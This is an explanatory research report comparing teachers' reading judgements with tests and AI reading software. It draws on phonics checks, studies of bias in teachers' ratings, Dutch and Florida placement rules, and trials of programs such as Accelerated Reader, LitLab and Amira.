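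### Teachers' phonics judgements in England

English schools allow a closer comparison between teachers' judgements and a short test. Since 2012, children in England have taken a phonics check at about age six, reading 20 real words and 20 invented ones aloud to a teacher. They need 32 correct to pass. Many teachers were already tracking pupils through six "phonic phases", from noticing sounds to reading and spelling unfamiliar words.

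Duff, Mengoni and colleagues (2015), in *Validity and sensitivity of the phonics screening check*, collected check results and teachers' phonics phase judgements from eight schools in York. They also tested 160 of the children separately and classed 16 as at risk because these children scored well below average for word reading or reading speed. Teachers had placed 15 of the 16 below the phase expected by the end of the year, and the check identified 14.

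The teachers achieved this by flagging more children. Of the other 144 children, they placed 47 below the expected phase, a specificity of 67 percent, while 31 failed the check. The paper reports the check's specificity as 82 percent, but the counts of children imply 78 percent. By either figure, the check wrongly flagged fewer able readers than the teachers did, and the difference of one child in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

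Duff and colleagues concluded that a compulsory check was unnecessary where teachers had good training in phonics, and that the money would be better spent on training. Their results support this for York, where the local authority had trained teachers well and pupils read better than average, but don't show that teachers elsewhere would do as well. The teachers made their judgements in May, before the check in June, so they couldn't have copied its results. But their earlier judgements had affected what they taught each child. If a teacher had wrongly put a child in a low phase, the child would have had easier lessons and might have scored badly for that reason.

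The check also depended on teachers' marking. Many more children scored 32 or 33 than 30 or 31, and the pattern was even stronger in the national results. One suggested explanation is that teachers, who knew the pass mark in advance, gave borderline children the benefit of the doubt. Software would not do this, but a teacher who has heard the child read all year might sometimes be right to.

### Running records, book levels and everyday observation

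In most of these studies, teachers gave a general rating, and teachers base such ratings on very different evidence. In one of the Finnish samples, 24 class teachers described how they decided who needed support. More than half used only observation and similar informal methods, and 13 percent used tests. Among 27 special education teachers, nearly 90 percent used tests, usually along with other methods.

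Teachers can misjudge children's reading when they combine evidence loosely. Virinkoski and colleagues describe an American study by Bailey and Drummond in which teachers' ratings of early reading skills correlated only weakly with test scores. Bailey and Drummond blamed the teachers' reliance on a mixture of old and new classroom materials, observations and class tests. When teachers used a literacy checklist, they identified more of the children at risk.

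A running record is more systematic, but a single disputed error can change the level. Nese and Kamata found about 98 percent agreement between trained assessors, and even at that rate two people would disagree about roughly one word in a 65-word passage.

Using more passages gives more consistent results. For a child who misreads 6 percent of words at random, the chance of scoring in the instructional band rises from 46 percent on one such passage to 72 percent on three combined. This assumes the three texts are equally hard, so books that share a letter level but differ in difficulty would give less consistent results.

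Using more passages can't establish whether a book level measures the right thing. *Rapid online assessment of reading and phonological awareness (ROAR-PA)* notes that researchers have questioned the validity of Fountas and Pinnell levels, although the assessment remains among the most widely used. Its team still compared their computer-based test with the Fountas and Pinnell levels that teachers in California had given to first- and second-graders, because the schools used those levels. A strong match would show that a program could reproduce a school's existing decisions, but those decisions might still be wrong.

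To evaluate a benchmark kit properly, a school would need to have two teachers independently assess the same children with different books, then compare the levels with results from a separate reading test. Checking whether two people agree when marking the same recording would not be enough, because it doesn't measure how the choice of book, the questions about the story and the child's mood that day affect the level.

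### Adding a teacher's rating to a test

Teachers and tests miss different children, so using both should help. Virinkoski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Flynn and Rahbar in which kindergarten teachers using a traditional rating scale identified 30 percent of the children who later read poorly. Flynn and Rahbar's own screening tests identified 81 percent, and the tests and teachers' ratings together identified 88 percent.

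That gain should be reported with a matching figure for false alarms. Helping every child flagged by either the teacher or the test can't lower sensitivity below that of the test alone, even if the teacher flags children at random. In the earlier group of 100 children, 20 have a difficulty. If the teacher and the test are each right 80 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, together they would catch about 19 of the 20, compared with 16 for either alone. They would also wrongly flag about 29 of the other 80, instead of 16.

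Researchers can avoid this problem by putting the rating and the test scores into one statistical model and measuring how well it separates the two groups at every possible cut-off. *Comparing options for screening of reading difficulties in middle school* (2024) used this method to predict which of 193 American sixth-graders in 12 classrooms would reach proficiency on the end-of-year state test. No single screening test was good enough, but combinations of two or three that measured different skills, such as reading aloud plus multiple-choice comprehension questions, did better. Adding a brief teacher rating improved the predictions further, although the benefit depended on which tests were already in the model.

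A teacher's rating should add most when the teacher knows something the tests don't measure. For example, if a school measures only words read correctly per minute, it isn't testing comprehension directly, and a teacher who talks to the child about books can provide some information about it. If the school also gives a comprehension test, the teacher's rating may repeat much of what the scores already show.

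*A comparison of methods to screen middle school students* (Nelson, Van Norman and Lackner, 2016) compared earlier state test scores, teachers' ratings and several ways of combining them for 614 pupils. The earlier test score was the strongest single predictor of the next one. Schools already have these scores for older pupils, so a new screening test or a teacher's rating has to improve on them. Six-year-olds have no earlier scores, so screening tests and teachers' ratings are more valuable in the first years of school.

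### Whether a test is a fair standard for teachers

All these comparisons treat the test score as correct, even though some of the disagreement with teachers comes from error in the test. A teacher could fairly object that the test lasted a few minutes, while the teacher has listened to the child for months.

The tests in Kaufmann's analysis had an average reliability of 0.86. Correcting for their measurement error raises the average correlation from 0.58 to 0.62, and also correcting for inconsistency in the teachers' judgements raises it to 0.65. Random error in the tests therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correction may be too small, however, because many reliability figures come from a single sitting and so don't include day-to-day differences.

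It also can't correct for a test that measures the wrong skill, or only part of the right one. In the German study by Hertel and colleagues, scores on the word and text parts of the same test correlated at 0.59, while teachers' text ratings correlated with the text scores at 0.56. The word test would therefore have predicted how well children understood texts hardly more accurately than the teachers did.

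The York results give the objection more support. Teachers' judgements of children's phonic phases correlated with reading comprehension at 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the phonics check, even though both were supposed to measure phonics. The teachers had apparently drawn on some of what they knew about the children's wider reading, which made their judgements more informative about reading as a whole but less exact as a measure of phonics. The check better predicted how well children read invented words.

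A teacher who has known a child for months may not use all that knowledge when giving a rating. In the German study, teachers spent about three minutes on each child's questionnaire and gave one number for words and one for sentences. A teacher who looked back through notes, listened to the child again and explained the decision might do better. These studies measure quick estimates, which busy teachers are also likely to give when a screening program requires a rating.

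Using a later test as the standard shows whether a judgement predicted later performance, but it still favours tests over teachers. A child who panics under time pressure may score badly this year and next, so the first score will predict the second well without describing how the child reads at home. A fairer standard would combine several readings on different days with questions about the texts, marked by people who know neither the teacher's estimate nor the program's score.

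## Which children teachers misjudge, and what happened when rules changed

A teacher can judge a class well on average and still rate some groups of children too low. To check for this, researchers compare teachers' ratings of pupils who got the same score on an externally marked test. When teachers have rated poorer children as weaker readers than richer children with the same score, researchers have usually called the difference bias.

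### Equal scores and unequal ratings

In *Stereotyped at seven?*, Campbell (2015) compared test scores with teachers' ratings for almost 5,000 seven-year-olds in England. The children took the tests for the Millennium Cohort Study, a national survey, and their teachers rated them as above or below average in reading and maths. Education Business' *Teachers perceive children from poor backgrounds as less able, study suggests* reports that a child from a low-income family had a 29 percent chance of a below-average rating for reading, compared with 20 percent for an equally able child from a high-income family.

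Teachwire's *Assessment vicious cycle* describes other gaps in the same data. Teachers tended to rate Black Caribbean children lower than White children with the same scores, and children with special educational needs lower than other children. When boys and girls had equal scores, teachers rated girls higher in reading and boys higher in maths. Campbell also found a gap between children who spoke different languages.

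*Test Scores, Subjective Assessment, and Stereotyping of Ethnic Minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2013) compared teachers' assessments of pupils in England with marks from outside examiners. Relative to White pupils, teachers underrated some ethnic minority groups and overrated others. The results fitted a model in which teachers judge a child partly by how other local pupils from the same group have done. Under that model, a teacher whose previous pupils from a group mostly struggled will expect less of the next child from that group, even if that child reads well.

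Teachers' bias can also vary by subject. *Stereotyping and ethnicity gaps in teacher assigned grades* (Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe, 2024) examines England's change from anonymously marked exams to grades based on teachers' predictions. When teachers assigned the grades, ethnic minority pupils got higher grades in maths and lower grades in English. A school therefore can't assume that a bias in maths marks also applies to reading.

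### How an imprecise test can make a fair teacher look biased

These comparisons treat equal scores as equal ability, but every score contains error. Suppose one group of children averages 95 on a reading test and another averages 105, and the test has a reliability of 0.88 within each group. A child from each group scores 100. The first child scored above that group's average, probably with a little luck, so the best estimate of the child's true score is 99.4. The second scored below the other group's average, probably with a little bad luck, so the best estimate is 100.6. Teachers who knew exactly how well such children read would, on average, rate those from the second group 1.2 points higher. A researcher who had only the test scores would record this as bias against the first group.

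Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, calculated how much of a well-known Dutch gap between children from richer and poorer families arises in this way. When Dutch children are about 12, their teachers advise which track of secondary school they should enter. The researchers had data on this advice, parents' income, and reading and maths scores for 148,019 pupils. Among children with the same scores, those whose parents earned one standard deviation more (about €38,000 a year) were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be advised to enter one of the two more academic tracks.

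The researchers then used the children's earlier tests to estimate the reliability of the latest one, which came out at 0.88 or 0.90 depending on the method. With the lower figure, the part of the gap that comes from test error is:

0.433 × 0.229 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012

The first number is how much the chance of academic-track advice rises with each extra point of ability, where a point is about one standard deviation. The second is the difference in ability associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in income. Test error therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 2.8 percentage points, leaving a gap of 1.6. Across the three methods that van Huizen and colleagues tried, test error explained between 35 and 43 percent of the gap, so more than half remained.

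In North Carolina, a similar correction reversed the result. *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers' Evaluations of Student Achievement* (Zhu, 2024) used state records for grades 3 to 8 from 2007 to 2013. Teachers rated each pupil's mastery of reading and maths from 1 to 4 before they saw the state test results, and the ratings had no direct consequences for teachers or pupils. Without the correction, teachers seemed to underrate Black pupils compared with White pupils who had the same scores. With it, teachers were 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points more likely to rate a Black pupil proficient in reading than a White pupil with equal tested achievement.

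The correction had a smaller effect in a Brazilian study that Zhu cites, where it halved the gap against Black pupils. Burgess and Greaves didn't make the correction, so they may have overstated the bias against groups with lower average scores. Part of the English income gap could have the same cause, since poorer children score lower on average.

### Other explanations for a gap

Correcting for random error doesn't show whether the test was fair. Zhu considers two main explanations for the North Carolina result. The state test may have underestimated Black pupils, in which case the teachers' higher ratings were closer to the truth. Or teachers may have inflated those ratings because they thought a high rating would look better. The available data couldn't settle the question, although the gap was about the same for Black and White teachers. Teachers did rate low-income pupils lower than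 other pupils of the same race with the same test scores.

Scoring software could create the same confusion. If a program counts a child's accent as misreading, a teacher who rates the child correctly will seem too generous.

Teachers may also be judging real differences in classroom work that a test doesn't measure. North Carolina told teachers to rate only mastery of the subject, and warned them that ordinary grades often reflect things like missing homework. Dutch teachers are supposed to consider motivation, attitude and classroom behaviour when they recommend a track. Lowering a child's rating for rarely finishing work would therefore be a mistake in North Carolina but acceptable in the Netherlands.

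Children's later progress can show whether the teachers were right. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026) followed Dutch pupils for DUO, the government's education agency. Among pupils who finished primary school in 2023, 47 percent of girls and 50 percent of boys had final advice for the more academic tracks. By the third year of secondary school, 12 percent of the girls had repeated a year or were below the advised level, compared with 20 percent of the boys. This suggests the advice was too low for girls relative to boys. If the test scores were right, English teachers had made the opposite mistake with seven-year-olds' reading, judging girls too high relative to boys.

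### The Dutch rule that a test can only raise the advice

Some school systems have changed how much weight they give to tests and to teachers' judgement. Two well-documented changes, in the Netherlands and Florida, involved tests without AI and affected placement in tracks and special classes, which is harder to reverse than a choice of book.

Dutch secondary schools have three main tracks. *Vwo*, the most academic, prepares pupils for university, *havo* for higher professional education, and *vmbo*, which has four levels, for vocational training. For years, the test at the end of primary school decided where a child went. Since 2014–15, the teacher's advice has come first and the test has been a second opinion. *Overgang van het primair naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2026), a government letter, describes the test as a way to notice pupils with stronger language and arithmetic skills than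 their teachers expected.

Until 2022–23, a school had to reconsider its advice if the test pointed to a higher level, but could leave it unchanged. Since 2023–24, the school has had to raise the advice in such cases unless that would be against the pupil's interests, and must give reasons for any exception. Under both versions, a low test result can't lower the advice.

Vreeken and colleagues compared the most disadvantaged 15 percent of pupils with the least disadvantaged 15 percent, using a score for educational disadvantage that depends mainly on family background. In each cell below, the first figure is for 2022–23, the last year of the old rule, and the second is for 2024–25.

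| Pupils | Tested above the teacher's advice | Advice raised, among those who tested above it | Advice raised, among the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most disadvantaged | 44% → 38% | 34% → 75% | 15% → 28% |
| Middle group | 35% → 28% | 28% → 69% | 10% → 19% |
| Least disadvantaged | 18% → 14% | 32% → 80% | 6% → 12% |
| All | 34% → 28% | 29% → 71% | 10% → 20% |

The most disadvantaged pupils gained the most from the stricter rule, because they were the most likely to score above the level their school had advised. But among pupils who scored above their advice, schools now raise it more often for the least disadvantaged, which they did not do under the old rule. Schools were slightly more likely to raise the advice for disadvantaged pupils if it was originally for a vocational level, and for advantaged pupils if it was for an academic one.

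Schools departed from the rule in 24 percent of cases in its first year and 29 percent in its second. Only 29 schools, about half a percent of the total, refused outright, making no changes in two years despite having at least five qualifying pupils. Location made a larger difference. Schools in the most urban areas raised 83 percent of qualifying pupils in 2024–25, compared with 63 percent in the least urban areas.

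The figures for pupils who tested above their advice exaggerate teachers' mistakes. Except at the top, test results come as a pair of neighbouring levels, while a teacher can name a single level, so a pupil with advice for *havo* can't get a matching result. The nearest are *vmbo/havo*, which counts as lower, and *havo/vwo*, which counts as higher. Among pupils with advice for the lowest *vmbo* level, 93 percent tested above it. Disadvantaged pupils get such advice more often, which explains much of their higher rate of testing above their advice. Where the advice was *havo/vwo*, 14 percent of both the most and the least disadvantaged pupils tested higher.

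Many of the changes were also small, and most were within the vocational levels or just above them. The share of pupils with final advice for *havo* or higher went from 25 percent before the stricter rule to 24 percent in 2024–25 among the most disadvantaged, and stayed at 81 percent among the least disadvantaged. Test results fell over the same period, which left fewer pupils to raise into the academic tracks. The rule may have kept disadvantaged pupils' advice from falling further, but it didn't narrow this gap.

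In 2020, the government cancelled the test when schools closed during the pandemic, so schools could not raise any pupil's advice. The share of pupils with final advice for *havo* or higher fell from 48.4 to 45.5 percent, then recovered to 48.8 percent the next year. Revisions after the test accounted for a little over half of the recovery, and higher initial advice accounted for the rest. The revisions raised the share by 2.7 percentage points among children with origins outside Europe and by 1.6 among children of Dutch origin.

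It is too early to know how pupils have fared under the stricter rule. The first of them reached the third year of secondary school only in autumn 2026, and DUO's latest third-year results are for pupils who left primary school in 2023. Of those pupils, just over 70 percent were at their advised level without having repeated a year. Among the most disadvantaged, 21 percent were below their advised level or had repeated a year, compared with 9 percent of the least disadvantaged.

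Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026), the Dutch education ministry, notes that disadvantaged pupils are also the most likely to end up at a higher school level than their teachers advised. Teachers' advice is therefore less accurate for these pupils in both directions, and a rule that can only raise it corrects only advice that was too low. Some pupils whose advice goes up will struggle, and researchers will need to compare the third-year results of the whole group with those of similar pupils whose advice stayed the same.

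### Testing every child in a Florida district

The Florida change concerned gifted classes. In most American districts, children are tested for these classes only if a parent or teacher suggests it. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied a large district where 60 percent of pupils, but only 28 percent of gifted third-graders, were Black or Hispanic. State law required an IQ of 130 for a place, or 116 for English learners and children who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

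From spring 2005, every second-grader took an in-class nonverbal reasoning test that lasted less than an hour. A high score made a child eligible for referral to a psychologist for a full IQ test. Parents and teachers could still refer other children, and the IQ requirements stayed the same.

| Third-graders | Gifted in 2004–05 | Gifted in 2006–07 | Rise in the odds, after allowing for earlier trends |
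|---|---|---|---|
| English learners and low-income children | 1.4% | 4.3% | 174% |
| All other children | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11% |
| Black children | 1.1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| Hispanic children | 2.1% | 5.7% | 118% |
| White children | 5.8% | 7.6% | 12% |

The odds are the number of children with a place divided by the number without one. The rises for White children and for "all other children" could easily be due to chance. After the change, the number of the district's 140 larger primary schools with no gifted third-graders fell from 13 to zero.

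Card and Giuliano also estimated which children the old system would have missed. About four in five were English learners or from low-income families, and only 29 percent had parents whose main language was English. Among English learners and low-income children, those found only by screening had the same average IQ as those parents and teachers would have referred anyway, but scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on state reading and maths tests. Parents and teachers had apparently looked for high achievers and missed children whose reasoning was ahead of their schoolwork.

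The gains disappeared after the district cut its budget for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011, the share of third-graders in gifted programmes was back at its 2004–05 level. If teachers had learned from the screening to recognise these children, the teachers' referrals should have preserved some of the increase.

The study covered a single district, which set a lower IQ requirement for disadvantaged children and used a screening test that needed little English. A reading test can't avoid language in the same way. Teachers also hear children read every week but rarely see a direct measure of nonverbal reasoning, so they may miss fewer weak readers than gifted pupils. The study measured who got a place, not how much the children benefited.

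### A one-way rule for reading levels

A high score on the Dutch test or the Florida screening test could improve a child's chances, but a low score couldn't cancel a teacher's recommendation. Schools could likewise let reading software raise the level a teacher chose for a child, but never lower it.

A one-way rule wouldn't make the levels more accurate. Suppose a teacher's estimate and a program's score each have a standard error of 10 words correct per minute, with unrelated errors, and the school always uses the higher one. The score it uses will be about 5.6 words too high on average, and its typical distance from the true score will still be 10 words. Averaging the two would reduce that distance to 7.1. The case for a one-way rule is that the school would rather make the less harmful kind of mistake.

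A higher recommendation for a Dutch secondary track gives the pupil more options, but a higher reading score can mean that a child gets less help. Because the software gave Maya an extra word, she lost a place in the group that gets the most help. A rule that always used the higher score would have made that mistake permanent.

A school therefore needs to choose which way the software may change each of the teacher's decisions. For extra help, the software could add a child to the list but not remove one the teacher had put there. For books, it could open harder texts to a child but not lock any the teacher had chosen. Maya would keep her extra lessons on her teacher's word, and could still try a harder book if the program suggested one.

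Helping every child whom either the teacher or the software flags also brings in more children who don't need help. Florida dealt with this by following its short test with a longer individual one. A school could likewise have someone listen again, within a few days, to each child whom only the software flagged.

That second check matters most for groups whose speech the software may misinterpret. If a program scores an English learner too low because of an accent, a one-way rule protects the child's access to books, since the teacher's higher level stands. But the same error also puts the child on the help list for lessons they may not need. Correcting it will probably take another listener or a test that doesn't depend on speech.

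The Dutch experience also suggests that schools should record every exception. If teachers can decline to raise a book level, the school should note the reason and count the refusals by family income, sex and first language. Without that count, a school that follows the rule in most cases might not notice if its exceptions mainly affect the children whom teachers already tend to underrate.

Florida's gains came from testing every child, which schools can also do with paper tests and teachers who listen to children read. Software helps if it makes yearly testing affordable, but the budget also has to cover the follow-up.

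## Trials of automated levels and of teachers using them

Testing every child is worth the money only if the children end up reading better. No published trial seems to have checked this by comparing classes where a program sets the levels with classes where teachers set them, while giving both groups the same books, reading time and extra lessons. Researchers have mostly tested whole programs that combine a level with extra reading, quizzes or spoken feedback, so when children improve, most of the gain may come from the practice.

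### Accelerated Reader

Accelerated Reader, a program from Renaissance, relies heavily on a reading level measured by a computer test. Pupils take the company's Star test, the software suggests books to fit the result, and pupils answer a computer quiz on each book they finish. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, has tested the program twice.

The first trial involved 349 pupils aged 11 and 12 who had left primary school reading below the expected level, in four secondary schools. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Accelerated Reader* reports three months of extra progress in comprehension. *Evaluation of the Accelerated Reader* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) gives an effect size of 0.24, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The schools carried out most of the evaluation themselves, with outside advice.

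The second trial was far larger, with 12,427 pupils in 181 primary schools. They started the program at age eight to ten, and evaluators from RAND and the University of Cambridge compared their national test results at the end of primary school with those of pupils in other schools. On average, Accelerated Reader's pupils made no extra progress. Among the younger pupils, those eligible for free school meals were a month ahead, but the margin of error included a small loss.

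The second trial is the better test of the level itself, because most comparison schools set aside a similar amount of time for reading. Accelerated Reader added the Star level, the suggested books and the quizzes, which together produced no measurable gain. But of the comparison schools that answered a survey, two-fifths used a general reading scheme with the older pupils, and almost half used a reading intervention. Jonathan Kay, the foundation's head of policy, concludes that the program was no more or less effective than what other schools were doing, and thinks pupils would probably suffer if schools dropped it without a replacement.

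In the first year, only 38 to 43 percent of pupils read for the program's ideal of 15 to 30 minutes a day, and in the second year a third of pupils no longer had access to it. This limited use may not explain the result, since following the program more closely was not associated with better scores.

Kay suggests that a computer-tested level helps most when teachers don't yet know their pupils, as at the start of secondary school. That would fit both trials. But the pupils in the first trial were also weak readers of a different age, and the trials differed in the test used and in how the schools ran the evaluation, so any of these could explain the gain.

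Schools also differ in how strictly they apply the level. Shivan Davis, in *Could Accelerated Reader be holding children's reading back?*, describes a school where pupils took quizzes on books they hadn't read, and where 13- and 14-year-olds stayed with *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* because the software rated it suitable. John Moore, Renaissance's UK director, replied that the program never prescribes or restricts books. But one parent wrote that staff had told children off for reading *Harry Potter* instead of the prescribed books, while another said their family barely used the suggested range. The level was treated as a decision in the first case and a recommendation in the second. An average across 181 schools can't show which use works better.

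### LitLab in Arkansas

A more recent study reported a large gain from LitLab, software that records children reading aloud from stories matched to their phonics lessons, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows teachers the results. The research group SETA-ED carried out the study in nine Arkansas elementary schools. Accelerate funded it and summarises it in *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026).

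Eighteen teachers of kindergarten to second grade volunteered, and families chose whether their children took part. The children used LitLab from 7 January 2026 until state testing began on 14 April. The researchers paired them with children in other classrooms who had similar autumn screening results and background data. The 208 LitLab children scored 6.38 points higher on the state literacy test than their 202 matched peers, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.60). Accelerate equates the gain with two to three months of extra reading growth.

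This is more than twice the average of about 0.16 in studies of reading technology, even though the children practised for only about half the planned time. The median child logged 255 minutes in total. Teachers who volunteer for such a study may already give more reading practice than their colleagues, and families who opt in may read more at home. The researchers had no data about the teachers to help them adjust for this.

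The autumn screening result was also crude, because it sorted children only into "ready" and "at risk". Suppose the LitLab children had started 0.3 standard deviations ahead, and the screening divided children into equal halves. Matching on that result alone would remove a little under two-thirds of their lead, leaving them about 0.11 ahead before they used the program. The background data may have reduced the remaining difference, but nobody can check by how much. The analysis also excluded another 80 LitLab children, mostly White second-graders, who had no close match.

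Before seeing any results, the researchers registered a plan to analyse scores on separate reading skills. These differ by grade, so the researchers switched to the overall score to combine the grades. This weakened the protection that registering a plan normally gives against choosing a favourable measure. On the separate skills, all nine estimates favoured LitLab, but none was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. The samples were too small to detect modest effects. LitLab may well have helped, but probably by less than 0.38.

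It is even harder to say whether the program's scores contributed. Children's test results rose with their recorded reading time, up to a total of about 33 minutes, and then levelled off. Since children in the same class practised for similar amounts of time, this could reflect good teachers as much as useful practice. Teachers who spent longer looking at the dashboard did not consistently have higher-scoring pupils. This is consistent with the practice mattering more than the information on the dashboard, but eighteen teachers are too few to be sure.

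The scores would also be a poor way to set reading levels. A reading rate calculated from LitLab's practice data had a correlation of only 0.52 with state test scores, and a soft voice or a noisy room could cause a low rate. Accelerate advises schools to use a screening test to find struggling readers instead.

### Tutors that listen

Besides testing children, Amira recommends stories, listens to the child read them and helps with difficult words. It has been studied more than LitLab, but much of the research has the same weakness. *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that most studies of Amira compare children who used it more with children who used it less. Stanford SCALE, a research initiative, summarises a similar comparison by Nicholas Gage for a digital reading tutor. Children who averaged at least 15 minutes a week had clearly higher DIBELS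 scores than those who hardly used it.

Such comparisons can make a useless program look effective, because stronger readers may use it more. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, found this pattern of use in two American districts. They gave 355 children access to an AI literacy platform and randomly assigned some to work with a person who encouraged them. Of the children working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the platform. Those who used it tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education.

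Encouragement raised average use by about one minute a week in the first district and four in the second, but did not improve reading. Both groups had the platform, so these trials can't show whether it works. The provider recommends 30 minutes a week, but children working alone averaged two in one district and five in the other. A program that worked out reading levels from this practice would have almost no reading to base them on for many of the children.

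Studies that compare Amira's users with similar non-users have found smaller gains than LitLab's. *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public Schools* (Shah, Scanlan and Wall, 2025) reports one such comparison, made under contract to the company. Schwartz describes the effects on DIBELS scores as small but statistically significant. *Amira*, a page on the program-rating website Evidence for ESSA, describes a matched study of 15,424 Texas children in which Amira's users were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations in kindergarten and 0.06 in first grade.

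The same page describes a randomised trial of Amira's forerunner, the Reading Tutor. For seven months, 178 struggling readers in grades 1 to 4 read for 20 to 25 minutes a day, either with the software or silently. The software group finished 0.64 standard deviations ahead. Both groups had the same amount of time, so extra minutes can't explain the difference. The gain could still have come from reading aloud, from help with hard words or from better-chosen stories. A third group that read aloud to an adult would have been useful.

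In *Using Amira to Increase Performance on North Dakota State Assessments*, Amira Learning also cites a 2023 randomised trial in Utah and says that its program significantly outperformed the alternative. That trial is not one of the two studies behind Amira's Evidence for ESSA rating.

A Dutch experiment did separate the effect of practice from that of the software's judgement. Bai, Hubers and colleagues (2023), in *An ASR-enabled Reading Tutor*, randomly assigned 752 first-graders to three versions of a program. The children used it at least twice a week for six weeks, and all of them read words and stories twice. Between the two attempts, one group learned which words they had misread, another had to reread some words without learning why, and the third received no feedback.

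When the software judged the first attempt at a word wrong, its accuracy score for the second attempt rose by about 26 points with explicit feedback, 24 with the unexplained request and 20 with no feedback. Rereading the word without feedback therefore produced nearly four-fifths of the gain seen with explicit feedback. Some of that gain may not reflect better reading, because a word the software had wrongly marked down would probably score better the next time anyway. Feedback still made a difference, but these results cover only the moments between two attempts, and the software was judging single words, not setting a reading level.

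Trials of the American program Assessment-to-Instruction come closer to testing the use of a level. The program uses children's scores in skills such as vocabulary and decoding to recommend how much of each kind of teaching they need. Seven randomised trials have supported it in combination with the individualised lessons it was built for. This is good evidence that acting on detailed scores can help, but the benefit can't be credited to the scores alone.

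In March, Boston University (2026) announced an independent randomised trial of Amira. Its *Study of AI and Human Tutoring for Early Reading Development* describes three groups of first- and second-graders, who get Amira's tutoring, one-to-one tutoring from a person, or ordinary lessons. Human tutoring is a much more demanding comparison than silent reading. But a good result would support Amira's tutoring, which schools could buy without letting Amira set reading levels.

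### Whether children should read at their level

Even a perfectly accurate reading level won't help if the school then gives the child the wrong book. Shanahan, in *AI in Reading Comprehension Instruction* (2026), says that children gain more from texts they can't yet read well than from texts at their own level. On this view, an easy text lacks the difficult words and sentences that the child needs to learn to handle. Teachers have heard since the 1940s that children learn best from texts at their own reading level, but Shanahan says that research has "overwhelmingly rejected that idea".

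Randomised trials partly support Shanahan. Morgan, Wilcox and Eldredge (2000), in *Effect of Difficulty Levels on Second-Grade Delayed Readers Using Dyad Reading*, had weak readers share books with stronger classmates. The books were at the weaker child's level, or two or four grades above it, and the children with books two grades above gained most.

In *Teaching Reading to Poor Readers in the Intermediate Grades*, O'Connor, Bell and colleagues (2002) tutored weak readers individually with texts at either their reading level or their grade level. Both groups improved more than untutored children, but the least fluent readers gained more from texts at their reading level. A 2010 trial by O'Connor, Swanson and Geraghty, *Improvement in Reading Rate Under Independent and Difficult Text Levels*, found no clear difference between practising with easier and harder texts.

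In all three trials, someone sat with the child and helped. The trials support using harder books in lessons, but they are a poor guide to what a child should read alone, and much of the matching done by programs like Accelerated Reader is for reading alone. The result for the least fluent readers fits Louise Baigelman's argument that teenagers who are still learning to decode need some texts they can read.

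People who use levelled books make a similar case. Moore says that pupils can read the suggested books "without frustration", and that teachers should also suggest books that stretch them. McREL, in a paper supporting the Literacy Footprints guided reading system, argues that research supports texts at the child's level when a teacher uses them with a small group, but acknowledges that the system itself lacked evidence that it worked.

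Language models have also made it easy to rewrite a text to fit the child. Shanahan asked ChatGPT to simplify a page of *Little House on the Prairie*. In the original, the family leaves the house "lonely and empty in the clearing among the big trees", while in the new version they "drove away and never came back". The new version is easier to read, but it leaves nothing to discuss about how the house looked or felt. The tools also may not produce the level a teacher asks for. Schwartz reports that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tried six of them and often got texts that were more complex than requested.

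Court Shuller, in *We Must Stop Using AI to 'Level-Down' Our Students* (2026), describes using AI to simplify texts as a literacy coach in New Jersey. On a colleague's advice, Shuller recommended a tool that could turn chapters of *All Quiet on the Western Front* into third-grade summaries for eighth-graders in special education. Shuller also used the tool with a student who had dyslexia and ADHD. The student waited to be given the answers and forgot the text between sessions, so Shuller went back to reading the real book with the student. This account covers one coach's experience and has no comparison group.

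If most children past the beginner stage can learn from harder texts with a teacher's help, a small error in measuring their reading level matters little when choosing their books for class. It still matters for extra lessons, where a cut-off may decide who gets a place.

### Teachers and a wrong suggestion

For those decisions, many schools rely on a teacher to catch the software's mistakes. A teacher can err through automation bias, for example by accepting an "at risk" rating for a child they have heard read well. A teacher can also err through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's good advice, for example by ignoring a correct warning because the program was wrong about another child last week.

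*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. It also cites Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when they could modify it. Teachers may therefore be more willing to accept a program if they can override its reading levels, whether or not their changes make the levels more accurate.

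No published experiment seems to have measured how often teachers correct a wrong reading level. The nearest evidence is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, for which Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a wrong score of 5 out of 10. The correct score was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the score came from either an AI or a colleague.

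When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought an AI had given it chose final marks that were, on average, 22 percent further from the correct one than those chosen by teachers who thought a colleague had given it. When the score was too generous, its supposed source made no clear difference.

Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, adds that the teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Their distrust didn't make them check its work more carefully. The researchers think the AI's harshness made it look rigorous. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more tech-confident teachers, so schools can't assume that the teachers most comfortable with the software will supervise it best.

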